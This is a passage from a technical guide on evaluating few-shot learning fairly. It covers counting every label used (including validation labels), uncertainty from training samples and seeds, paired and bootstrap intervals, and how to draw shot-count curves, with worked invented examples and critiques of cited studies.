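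That is encouraging, but it doesn't overturn the earlier negative result. The comparison was with a single setting shared by all the tasks, so it can't show how far each prequential choice was from the best setting for its own task, which is the gap Perez and colleagues measured. Also, when the recorded result is the loss, the prequential average is the same kind of calculation as MDL, which did badly at choosing prompts.

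The number of examples probably explains part of the difference. With prequential training, choosing a setting for each task instead of using a shared one raised Gemma-2 9B's accuracy by 9.5 points with 150 examples, but by only 2.9 points with 30. Prequential selection is a sensible default with 100 or more labels, but with ten it is unlikely to do much better than a reasonable guess.

### Averaging over settings instead of choosing

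Luo and colleagues avoid the choice altogether. Their hyperparameter ensemble (researchers call settings such as the learning rate hyperparameters) trains one model for each setting in a grid and averages the models' outputs. For an image x and N settings,

S(x) = (1/N) × [g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + g_N(x)]

where gᵢ(x) is the list of class scores from the model trained with setting i. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average score.

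In an invented example, three settings give a message scores of 4.0, 3.0 and 0.5 for payments, and 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5 for cards. The averages are 2.5 and 1.8, so the ensemble labels the message as payments even though the third setting scored cards higher. The scores have no fixed scale, so a bad setting that produces very large scores can outweigh several good ones.

Luo and colleagues tested nine settings with the image model DINOv2-small on 50 one-shot tasks from each of two datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

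| Dataset | Worst setting | Average setting | Best setting | Ensemble over learning rates | Ensemble over learning rates and training passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 63.3 |

On EuroSAT, the ensemble nearly matched the best setting even though three of the nine settings scored below 46%. A tester who can't tell which settings are bad is much better off using the ensemble than picking one setting at random.

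But the score comes from an ensemble, and most users want a single model. On Aircraft, the ensemble scored about 1.5 points higher than the best single setting, so some of its accuracy came from combining models. To get that gain, a team would have to store and run nine models, or 27 with the largest grid that Luo and colleagues describe. If the few-shot model is an ensemble, the supervised baseline should be one too.

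The grid also depends on labels from another dataset. Luo and colleagues find the settings that perform best on average on a held-out dataset, then build the grid around them by multiplying and dividing the learning rates by five. The method needs no extra labels from the target task, but by the earlier definitions it is multi-distribution rather than true few-shot learning. The width of the grid seems to matter little, since accuracy remained stable when they changed the factor to three or ten, but a grid centred in the wrong region could still fail.

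### Validation images outside the budget

Five years after the paper on true few-shot learning, some researchers still don't count validation labels. In *LAMP*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapt CLIP by combining predictions based on several of its layers. They choose the mixture using labelled validation images, which are "not counted toward the support budget". Their 4-shot test on EuroSAT uses 40 training images and 5,400 validation images, so the "4-shot" figure covers less than 1% of the labels. On ImageNet, they choose settings and report accuracy on the same 50,000 images, following the code released with two earlier methods.

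Ye and colleagues disclose all this, and they measured how much the validation labels help. They repeated the 4-shot EuroSAT test with ten new training samples and two versions of CLIP. The table shows LAMP's average gain over a baseline that uses only CLIP's final layer.

| Validation images per class | Total labels, including training | Gain with ViT-B/16 | Gain with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
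| 4 | 80 | 3.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 540 | 5,440 | 5.3 points | 6.7 points |

With one validation image per class, the procedure fell back on the baseline in 19 of 20 trials. LAMP can therefore help with modest numbers of labels, but it needs thousands to reach its full advantage on this dataset.

At 4 shots, LAMP also uses four validation images per class, which doubles the number of labels, so the fair comparison is with a baseline trained on eight images per class. Across all 11 datasets, LAMP scored 77.7% at 4 shots, while the ViT-B/16 baseline scored 76.3% at 4 shots and 79.3% at 8. This comparison is imperfect because the baseline also used the full validation sets to choose its settings. Still, it suggests that a few extra labels per class may help more when used for training than for choosing a mixture.

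Similarly, in the medical study *Few-Shot, Now for Real*, Silva-Rodríguez, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) found that a linear classifier gained more from training on the extra labels, with fixed settings, than from using them as a validation set. Their protocol therefore has no validation set. They test every method on nine datasets of tissue samples, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, using settings that are either fixed or chosen from the training examples.

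The protocol also drops the assumption that a few-shot sample contains every class equally often. In the "realistic" version of a 4-shot task with five classes, the tester draws 20 examples at random according to how common each condition is, so a rare disease may not appear. The "relaxed" version guarantees at least one example of each class. The table shows 4-shot accuracy, averaged over the classes and then over the three kinds of image.

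| Method | Balanced | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Linear classifier started from text descriptions | 59.0 | 55.3 | 54.4 |
| LP++ | 58.0 | 56.1 | 53.9 |
| TIP-Adapter, fine-tuned | 63.1 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| TIP-Adapter, no training | 60.8 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0 | 61.1 | 60.2 |

The fine-tuned TIP-Adapter is the best of these methods on balanced samples, but on realistic ones it does no better than the unadapted models. The training-free version does far worse than the unadapted models. Its fixed settings may be partly to blame, but a hospital without validation labels couldn't tune them either. SS-Text+, the researchers' own method, relies more on the text description of a class when it has fewer images of that class, which explains why its performance drops so little.

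### What a balanced sample costs

A balanced sample can hide labels even without a validation set, because someone has to search for examples of the rare classes. If 4% of the bank's messages are about fraud, finding 16 fraud reports means labeling about 400 messages. A 16-shot sample keeps only 48 of those labels, but a supervised baseline could have trained on all 400.

The bank could instead label 48 random messages. It would then have about two fraud reports on average, and a 14% chance of having none. At 4 shots, with 12 random messages, that chance rises to 61%. Performance on a balanced benchmark is little evidence of how a method would perform with so few fraud examples, or none. If the bank already has a file of confirmed fraud cases, however, a balanced sample may be realistic.

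Baklouti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *PRiSM*, tested adaptation methods for CLIP on deliberately uneven samples from ten datasets. Under severe imbalance, with most of the classes present, several methods did worse with more labels. Between 4 and 16 shots, TIP-Adapter fell from 49.6% to 33.3%, and APE, another training-free method, fell from 63.6% to 54.2%. CoOp improved slightly, from 58.2% to 59.9%, compared with a rise from 65.3% to 72.5% when the classes were nearly balanced.

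Baklouti and colleagues' samples become more uneven as they grow, so their results don't show that extra labels are harmful in themselves. They give each class one example and distribute the rest unevenly, so a quarter of a 4-shot sample is balanced by design, but only a sixteenth of a 16-shot sample. They also draw the class proportions of the test set independently, so a class that dominates training may be rare in the test. A random sample of the bank's messages would be uneven too, but in roughly the same way as the messages the model will have to sort.

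### Unlabelled text from the test set

The bank may also have thousands of unlabelled messages. A language model can continue its pretraining on them before it is trained on any labels. These messages don't count towards the label budget, but a rival method may lack them.

It is less obvious whether a model may train on the unlabelled test messages. RAFT, a benchmark for few-shot text classification, gives competitors 50 labelled examples per task and the unlabelled test set, and encourages them to pretrain on the test set. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) checked whether this inflates scores.

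For each of 25 tasks, Dubey drew a small labelled training set, a test set and a separate set of unlabelled texts as large as the test set. He then compared three versions of the same model. The first was only fine-tuned on the labelled set. The second was trained on the separate unlabelled texts before fine-tuning, and the third was trained on the test texts, without their labels, before fine-tuning. He repeated this 20 to 100 times per task with BERT and GPT-2, two older language models.

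Training on the separate texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the model and the amounts of data. Training on the test texts instead of the separate texts changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points, with no consistent direction. The result was similar for Mistral 7B, a newer model, which Dubey tested without any labelled examples. Repeated sampling was essential because a single sample per task would often have shown an apparent bias in either direction.

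The study is good evidence that this kind of pretraining does not inflate a model's score on that test set. It doesn't cover cases where people adjust their prompts after reading the test texts, or where a method assigns provisional labels to the test items and trains on them.

Dubey still recommends finding out whether a model was trained on the test texts. A model trained on one benchmark's texts may beat a rival on that benchmark but not on others. For the bank, training on unlabelled messages from its own inbox is a legitimate benefit, since future messages will come from the same source. But because this training adds several points, any baseline should have the same messages.

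### The label ledger

Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that influenced any decision, including the choice of prompt, training objective or model architecture. They also recommend reporting every setting considered and how many times anyone evaluated a model on the test set, ideally once. If researchers act on a test score, the test labels become validation labels and count toward the total. An example that serves several purposes counts once, so cross-validation and prequential selection add nothing to the total.

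The last column of this ledger describes an invented "16-shot" result with ten classes.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for training or for the prompt | Total, and number in each class | 160, with 16 per class |
| Labels for choosing settings, prompts or methods | Total, and number of alternatives compared | 1,000, to compare 24 settings |
| Labels discarded | Total, and the reason | 340 surplus examples of common classes |
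| Label budget | Sum of the three lines above | 1,500 |
| Test labels | Total, and number of evaluations | 2,000, evaluated once |
| Labels from other datasets | Names of the datasets, and what they helped to choose | One public dataset, for the range of learning rates |
| Settings from earlier papers | Whether the earlier researchers tuned them on this dataset; if so, add those labels to the budget | Stopping point, tuned on a different dataset |
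| Unlabelled examples of the task | Total, and whether they include test items | 5,000, none from the test set |

The supervised baseline for this result should have 1,500 labels, and the same 5,000 unlabelled examples if it can use them.

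## Measuring the uncertainty from small training samples

Two teams can use the same method and label the same number of examples, yet report very different few-shot scores because they labelled different examples. Luo and colleagues measured this effect on EuroSAT by repeatedly drawing one labelled image per class, fine-tuning the image model DINOv2-small on each draw, and recording the accuracy. The 95% range for a single draw ran from under 50% to over 80%. They call this the "sampling lottery", and point out that earlier papers usually report one draw, or the average of about three, without error bars, so a different random seed could have reversed their rankings.

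### Four sources of variation

A few-shot score depends on the training examples, the training seed, the test items and the datasets. Measuring the variation from each of these requires separate repetitions.

| What varies | How to measure its effect | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Draw new training samples and retrain on each | Test set and seed |
| Training seed | Retrain on the same sample with new seeds | Training sample and test set |
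| Test items | Resample the test items, with no retraining | Trained models |
| Datasets | Repeat the whole comparison on other datasets | Methods and test procedure |

The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. In fine-tuning, it usually sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples, so *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) treats the seed as a factor that combines the two. In-context learning adds no new weights, but the order of the examples in the prompt can still change the model's answers.

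Not every question involves all four sources. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) distinguishes evaluating a finished system from evaluating a method. A bank that has already trained a model on 48 labelled messages needs to know how that model will handle future messages, so only the test items are random. Someone deciding whether to recommend the method to other banks also has to vary the training examples and the seed.

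A common shortcut is to train with three seeds on one fixed sample, but this can't reveal anything about the effect of the sample. In an invented example, accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points between samples and 2 points between seeds. With n samples and r seeds for each, the variance of the mean is

Var(mean) = 6² ÷ n + 2² ÷ (n × r)

With three seeds on one sample, the true standard error is 6.1 points, but an estimate based on the spread of the three scores would be about 1.2. Running a hundred seeds on that sample would only reduce the true standard error to 6.0. Using three samples with one seed each also takes three runs, but reduces it to 3.7. It is better to change both the sample and the seed on every run, unless the aim is to separate their effects.

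Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, measured each source of variation separately. They changed one source ten times while holding the others fixed and computed the standard deviation of the ten scores. They then averaged the standard deviations over 100 combinations of the other sources for fine-tuning and 20 for in-context learning. On seven text-classification datasets, the choice of labelled examples and the split between training and test data mattered most consistently. Once they separated the order of the examples from the other sources, they found that it had no consistent effect on in-context learning, although earlier studies had reported that in-context learning was always sensitive to it. They gave each task 1,000 labelled examples, and the choice of examples probably matters even more with 48.

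### Intervals and paired differences

The usual 95% interval for a mean over n training samples is

mean ± t × s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the n scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The value of t is 4.30 for three samples, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as n grows. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the long-run mean.

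In this invented example, two methods train on the same five samples.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 71 | 78 | 64 | 75 | 72 | 72 | ±6.5 |
| Method B | 69 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 70 | 70 | ±7.3 |
| A − B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ±0.9 |

The separate intervals overlap almost completely, but A won on every sample. Both methods did well on sample 2 and badly on sample 3, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared variation. The formula is

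Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. Here the variance of the difference is 27.5 + 35 − 2 × 31 = 0.5. If the methods had trained on different samples, the covariance would have been zero and the interval for the difference about ±8.

The two methods in this example are almost perfectly correlated, which makes it easier to show a difference between them. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods on the same traffic-sign recognition tasks. With that correlation, the interval in the example would be ±5.6, and five samples wouldn't be enough to show that A is better.

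Results from Ye and colleagues show that pairing can help a lot or very little. With one training image per class, their method LAMP averaged 72.18% and its baseline 71.17%, with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.47 points over three samples. The standard deviation of the paired gain was only 0.06, which gives a gain of 1.00 ± 0.15. With four images per class, the standard deviations were 0.23 and 0.12 for the two methods and 0.26 for the gain, about what uncorrelated scores would produce. Three samples are too few to tell whether the correlation had disappeared.

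### Tasks that reuse the same images

Image benchmarks often consist of hundreds of small tasks that testers draw at random from one dataset, so the same image can appear in many tasks. The confidence interval narrows as testers add tasks, even though they add no new images. Lafargue and colleagues call this interval closed, and it gives the range to expect from new tasks built from the same images. An open interval comes from tasks that share no images, and gives the range to expect from new images of the same kind.

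Each of their tasks had five classes, with five training images and 15 test images per class, or 100 images in all. The test portion of DTD, a collection of texture photographs, has 840 images. Across 600 tasks, each image appears about 71 times on average. Only eight tasks could be drawn without reusing an image. The table shows the intervals for logistic regression on CLIP's features, in percentage points.

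| Dataset | Images | Closed interval, 600 tasks | Open interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 840 | ±0.52 | ±4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | ±0.88 | ±1.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | ±0.87 | ±0.92 |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 151,545 | ±0.78 | ±0.63 |
| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

Across the 36 pairs of intervals in Lafargue and colleagues' main table, the open interval is on average four times as wide as the closed one. They write the reverse, that closed intervals are on average 3.8 times larger than open ones.

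Open intervals are narrower on very large datasets simply because they include more tasks. On Quickdraw, 600 tasks use less than 1% of the images, so images rarely repeat and reuse has little effect. The open procedure continues past 600 tasks. A width of ±0.36 corresponds to about 2,000 tasks, but the dataset could supply more than 70,000, so the researchers probably stopped early.

Paired tests recover much of the precision that open intervals lose. Lafargue and colleagues made 135 comparisons between combinations of model and method. Using separate open intervals, 57 of the comparisons were conclusive. Using paired tests on the same tasks, 94 were.

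In one case, on Traffic Signs, the paired test reversed the conclusion from closed intervals. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that a method can do better than another on a particular dataset but worse on the wider population of images. A simpler explanation may be that the open procedure samples without reuse, which exhausts the small classes, so later tasks can draw only on the large ones. One of the two methods scored 84.2% under the closed procedure and 74.9% under the open one. This gap is much larger than the intervals can explain, so the two procedures were probably testing different mixes of classes.

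The margins quoted earlier for FewTrans are also closed, because its 600 tasks per dataset reuse images. For example, the ten novel classes of DTD have only about 1,200 images in total.

### Fine-tuning that fails outright

The training seed can occasionally matter more than the sample. According to Pecher and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues found in 2020 that repeating fine-tuning with different seeds could put a smaller language model ahead of a larger one. Other researchers at the time traced some of the variation to runs that failed to learn the task.

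Accuracy can still vary widely between random seeds when a model is fine-tuned on few examples. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, ten times per task, changing only the seed. Accuracy on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect with only 400 training examples, averaged 74.7% with a standard deviation of 15.7 points. On RTE, the average was 76.2% and the standard deviation 15.4 points. Some of the failed runs collapsed to giving the same answer to every question, while others gave varied answers but hadn't learned a useful rule.

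A mean and a standard deviation describe results badly when some training runs collapse. Six COPA runs near 88% and four near 55% would average about 75%, though no run would have scored close to that. A small standard deviation doesn't necessarily show that training worked, either. NoisyTune, another training method, scored 55% on COPA with a standard deviation of zero, presumably because all ten runs had collapsed. It is safer to list every run's score and state how many runs failed.

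Bui and Wang attribute the failures to a conflict during training. Examples the model already gets right and examples it gets wrong push its weights in opposite directions, and the model stops learning when the two pushes cancel out. Their remedy weakens the push from the examples it gets right. It raised COPA accuracy to 88.1% and cut the average standard deviation over six tasks from 11.1 points to 1.4.

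Newer and larger models also vary between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three LoRA runs of a 35-billion-parameter language model that differed only in the seed. Their accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The researchers estimate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and that confirming one of 3.2 points would take about 40.

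*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports a similar problem in few-shot object detection, where the standard deviation over three seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. On one dataset, the three runs scored 11.6, 6.8 and 15.0 out of 100. The paper treats differences below about one point as ties, but that threshold is far too low for this dataset, where two runs of the same method would differ by about four points or more half the time.

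The scores of other models vary little with the seed. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) compares four models for reading chest X-rays, and the standard deviation of their ROC-AUC over three seeds ranged from at most 0.001 to 0.014. But the most seed-sensitive model averaged 0.579 in the repeats after scoring 0.616 in the original run. Finding out how stable a particular model is requires a few repeats.

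### Varying the samples and the test items together

In the invented example, the ± 0.9 in the paired result of 2 ± 0.9 doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of test items, because all the models were tested on the same messages. On a different test set, method B might have done better with every training sample.

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the results with replacement and recalculating the score many times. The crossed bootstrap, which Ye and colleagues use with 5,000 repetitions, resamples the training samples and the test items together:

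1. For every training sample and test item, record 1 if only method A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 otherwise.
2. Draw as many training samples as there were originally, with replacement.
3. Draw as many test items as there were originally, with replacement, and use the same items for every training sample.
4. Average the recorded values for the chosen samples and items.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

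An invented example with three training samples and five test items shows how this works.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sample 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sample 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The 15 values add up to 3, so A leads by 3 ÷ 15, or 20 points. Suppose one repetition draws sample 1 once and sample 3 twice, with items 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The values for those items add up to 3 for sample 1 and to 2 for sample 3, so A leads by (3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 15, or 47 points. Another repetition draws sample 1 once and sample 2 twice, with items 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and A trails by 20 points. Resampling the 15 values individually would be a mistake, because A beats B on item 1 with all three training samples, so those three values are evidence about only one test item.

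The crossed bootstrap works poorly with very few training samples. With three, one repetition in nine draws the same sample three times, and the part of the interval that comes from the samples extends only about 1.6 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with 4.3 using the t-distribution. The main intervals that Ye and colleagues report are probably too narrow, because they come from three training samples. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that these intervals also leave out the uncertainty from choosing settings.

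*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) uses a formula that suits small numbers of runs better. Applied to paired differences over n training samples, it becomes

SE² = V + s² ÷ n

where SE is the standard error, V is the variance from bootstrapping the test items alone, and s² is the variance of the differences between samples. In the example with five samples, s² is 0.5. Suppose the test set has 1,000 messages, and A and B disagree on a tenth of them, always the same ones. V is then about 1, SE² is 1.1, and the difference becomes 2 ± 2.1. Pairing had settled which method was better on these 1,000 messages, but not which would be better on new ones.

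Testers should say when their uncertainty estimate leaves out a source of variation. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) does this well. It notes that its intervals, which cover only the choice of test problems, "do not represent training-seed uncertainty", and it reports the results for each seed separately.

### Whether a lead would survive on other datasets

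Benchmarks often average over about ten datasets, and readers want to know whether a method that leads on those would also lead on a new one. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of adapting CLIP in 4,800 combinations of dataset, starting model, number of shots, training sample and prompt. Combinations from the same dataset share a test set and class names, so the paper computes confidence intervals by resampling whole datasets. Resampling the combinations individually would have made the intervals about a tenth as wide.

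Ten datasets are still few for a bootstrap. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 89.3% of the time. Building the intervals from the bootstrap standard error and the t-multiplier for nine degrees of freedom (2.26) raised the rate to about 94%.

Luo and colleagues' comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA has the same problem. LoRA led by 0.85 points on average over ten datasets, with a p-value of 9 × 10⁻⁷. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equal. That test treats every task as independent evidence. If each dataset's average counts as one observation, the lead is 0.85 ± 0.65 and the p-value is about 0.02, so the evidence that LoRA would win on new datasets is much weaker. Even this calculation assumes that the ten datasets are a random selection, but benchmark designers choose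 them deliberately.

The individual tests also seem to use fewer tasks than stated. In a paired t-test, t equals d × √n, where d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Luo and colleagues give n as 600 tasks per dataset. On CIFAR-100 they report a d of 0.55, which would make t about 13. But their p-value of 0.0003 corresponds to a t of about 3.9, which fits 50 tasks. The results for the other nine datasets also fit 50. They found no significant difference on six of the ten datasets, but a test on 50 tasks could easily miss a difference of one point.

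### How many samples to draw, and the worst case

The table gives the 95% interval for different numbers of training samples, with the test set fixed. It assumes a standard deviation of 8 points for accuracy, which roughly matches the one-shot EuroSAT case, and 2 points for a paired difference, which is an invented value.

| Training samples | Mean accuracy | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±19.9 | ±5.0 |
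| 5 | ±9.9 | ±2.5 |
| 10 | ±5.7 | ±1.4 |
| 20 | ±3.7 | ±0.9 |
| 30 | ±3.0 | ±0.7 |
| 100 | ±1.6 | ±0.4 |

Ten training sets are a reasonable minimum, and detecting a paired difference of about one point takes 20 to 30. Methods that train in seconds can be run on hundreds. Variation in scores between training sets also makes the number of labels at which one model overtakes another less certain.

Using three training samples is still common. In *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write programs that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. *AgentSSL* uses three random labelled sets per task because results can depend on which images are labelled. It reports that the agents' best programs beat the best human-designed methods in 8 of 12 settings, but one of those leads is only 0.76 points. Three samples could confirm a lead that small only if the paired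 differences between the two methods had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points or less.

Three training samples can also give similar results by chance. On DTD with four images per class, LAMP's gain over its baseline averaged 3.86 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 over three samples. When Ye and colleagues drew ten new samples, the gain averaged 2.49 points. Unless something else in the procedure changed, the standard deviation over the first three samples greatly understated the uncertainty.

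A precise mean doesn't tell a bank what to expect from its own sample. For one new sample, the 95% range is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1 ÷ n)

For method A in the invented example, this is 72 ± 16, compared with ±6.5 for the mean. The bank might accept an average of 72% but not a model that scores 56%. The tester should therefore report the lowest score beside the mean, along with the number of samples, because the lowest score tends to fall as the tester draws more. The chance that at least one sample comes from the worst tenth of possible samples is 41% with five samples and 88% with 20. The tester can also usefully report how often the few-shot model scored below the zero-shot one. If the bank will draw its own training sample at random, the tester should draw random samples too, rather than balanced ones.

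Drawing many training samples requires a large labelled pool, which researchers usually have and the bank doesn't. The extra labels don't count towards each run's label budget, provided nobody uses them to pick the best run. With only 48 labelled messages, the bank can vary the seed and retrain on random subsets of 36 to see whether the result depends on a few messages. The subsets overlap heavily, though, so the scores will probably vary less than they would if each run used an entirely new sample.

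## Drawing and reading shot-count curves

A shot-count curve plots test performance against the number of labelled training examples. Drawing one takes many more training runs than measuring a single score, but a single score can make the wrong method look better. Bornschein and colleagues compared in-context learning, full fine-tuning and a combination of the two on 23 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which the best language models of 2022 did badly. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three sizes of Gemma-2.

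| Method | 2B, 30 examples | 2B, about 150 | 9B, 30 examples | 9B, about 150 | 27B, 30 examples | 27B, about 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 37.2 | 37.6 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 64.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 50.7 | 52.8 | 69.7 | 62.6 | 72.6 |
| Both combined | 55.3 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 81.8 |

With 30 examples, in-context learning beats fine-tuning at every model size, although the two nearly tie at 27B. With about 150, fine-tuning wins by 8 to 13 points. A team that tested only one of these example counts would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. The crossing point also depends on the fine-tuning method. On the 9B model, LoRA is already slightly ahead of in-context learning with 30 examples.

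The combined method fine-tunes the model on few-shot prompts. Each training sequence contains several labelled examples followed by a new one, and training improves the model's answers to all of them. At test time, the prompt also starts with examples from the training set, so the same labels help through both the weights and the prompt without adding to the label budget. On a subset of eight tasks, the first example in the prompt brought most of the benefit, and the gains levelled off at about five examples.

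For each task, the researchers trained on 3, 5, 10, 30, 100 and usually 150 examples. Three tasks had only 46 to 87 training examples, so the last column for each model includes results from these smaller sets. They used five seeds and chose settings by prequential selection. For in-context learning, they report the best of several prompt lengths. If they picked the best length by test score, fine-tuning's lead at 150 examples is slightly understated.

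A lack of labels may be only part of the reason fine-tuning scored low with 30 examples. The prompts contained no instructions, so the model had to learn both the task and the answer format from the examples. On Hyperbaton, a choice between two sentences, the fine-tuned 2B model averaged 1.4% over the training run, while guessing would score 50%, so it was presumably answering in the wrong format. When the prompts also included examples, it averaged 85.2%.

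### Building the curve

The procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside one test set and use it at every training size.
2. Choose sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 shots.
3. Put the other labelled examples in random order and take each training set from the front of the list, so that every set contains all the smaller ones.
4. At each size, choose the settings again, using only the labels in that training set.
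5. Train and test the model at each size, then repeat from step 3 with new random orders.
6. Plot the mean scores and their intervals on a logarithmic axis, with the zero-shot score apart from the line.

Spacing shot counts by a constant factor suits how models learn, because 16 extra labels matter far more to a model that has 16 than to one that has 1,600. A linear axis would squeeze the few-shot results against the left edge, and Viering and Loog (2021) warn in *The Shape of Learning Curves* that small but real gains can disappear. Doubling the shot count at each step is a reasonable compromise when every point takes several fine-tuning runs.

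Shots per class are a natural unit for a balanced benchmark, but total labels work better when some classes are rare. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, fine-tuned small language models to sort one person's email. The 587 training emails included only seven offers and eight spam messages, so a curve with equal shots per class could not have gone past seven shots. Lucca instead used total labels, from 50 to 587. Shots per class can also mislead when results are averaged over datasets, because the same number of shots means more labels on a dataset with more classes. A plot can easily show both numbers under the axis.

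Nested training sets reflect how a team keeps adding labels to the ones it has. They also make comparisons between two sizes depend less on luck. But if the first dozen examples are unrepresentative, they stay in every larger set, so a single random order can produce a smooth curve that is too low throughout. Related examples should stay together. Lucca added whole email conversations at a time and kept each one entirely in either the training set or the test set.

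Researchers disagree about step 4. Viering and Loog recommend choosing settings again for each training set, because the best ones can depend strongly on its size. Lucca kept one set of LoRA settings throughout, so that the curve "measures data, not tuning". Lucca's approach shows how extra labels affect performance under fixed settings, while retuning shows what a team could achieve with each number of labels, which is more useful for choosing between methods.

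In Bornschein and colleagues' tests of Gemma-2 9B, using one shared setting for all tasks and sizes would have cut fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning at 150 examples from 13 points to under four. The loss was specific to their prequential training; under ordinary training, a shared setting did almost as well as separate ones.

A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the zero-shot score needs its own place. Lucca plots it as an open marker to the left of the line. Leaving it out is a serious omission, because a rising curve doesn't show that fine-tuning helped. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) describes adapting a model that measures fetal heads in hospital ultrasound images so that it works with a cheap handheld probe. Accuracy improved steadily from four training images upwards, but the adapted model was not significantly better than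 the unmodified one at any training set size.

### Training passes and weight updates

One pass over the training set is an epoch. Training usually adjusts the weights once per batch of examples, so

updates = epochs × examples ÷ batch size

With a small training set, a fixed number of epochs gives very few updates, while a fixed number of updates repeats the same few examples hundreds of times. The table shows both rules with a batch size of 16.

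| Labels | Updates in 3 epochs | Epochs in 600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 600 |
| 48 | 9 | 200 |
| 480 | 90 | 20 |
| 4,800 | 900 | 2 |

Training for a fixed number of epochs can understate performance at the low end of the curve, because smaller datasets then get fewer updates. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) cut three text datasets to 1,000 examples and fine-tuned BERT on each with 25 seeds. With three epochs, many more runs failed to beat the majority class than with the full datasets. When the small datasets got as many updates as the full ones, only one run failed across all three. Average performance was still lower than with the full data, and this remaining loss is due to having fewer examples. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also found that three epochs were usually too few for small datasets.

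Lucca's curve may have the same problem. Its smaller model, Tev1-0.8B, sorted 52.6% of test emails correctly with no fine-tuning and 49.3% after training on 50 labeled emails. Lucca kept a tenth of them for validation and trained on the rest for at most three epochs with a batch size of 16, which leaves about nine updates. The drop is only four or five emails out of 135, so it could also be chance.

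Using the same number of updates for every training set can cause the opposite problem, too much training on the smallest sets. In the ultrasound study, every set got 600 updates, and fine-tuning on two images made the model significantly worse than no fine-tuning. It had trained repeatedly on those two images and lost some of what it had learned from 800 hospital images. In particle physics, *JetParticle-JEPA* (2026) reports that the best number of updates increased with training set size.

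Recent work on language models gives no simple rule for the number of epochs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of updates, two models trained on long worked solutions did better on hard maths and science questions with fewer examples and more epochs. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fresh examples lowered validation loss while repeated passes did not, and that models began to overfit after about two epochs. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because the models' task scores in the second study held up even after the loss had started to rise.

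The safest approach is to choose the number of epochs separately for each training-set size, from a wide range. Bornschein and colleagues tried up to 15 epochs, and 15 was the best shared choice for fine-tuning at all three model sizes, so more might have helped. Setting a minimum number of updates takes less compute. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, always used at least 250 updates, which sometimes meant more than 100 epochs.

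### Power laws and extrapolation

On many tasks, the error falls roughly as a power law with an offset:

e(n) = α + η × n^γ

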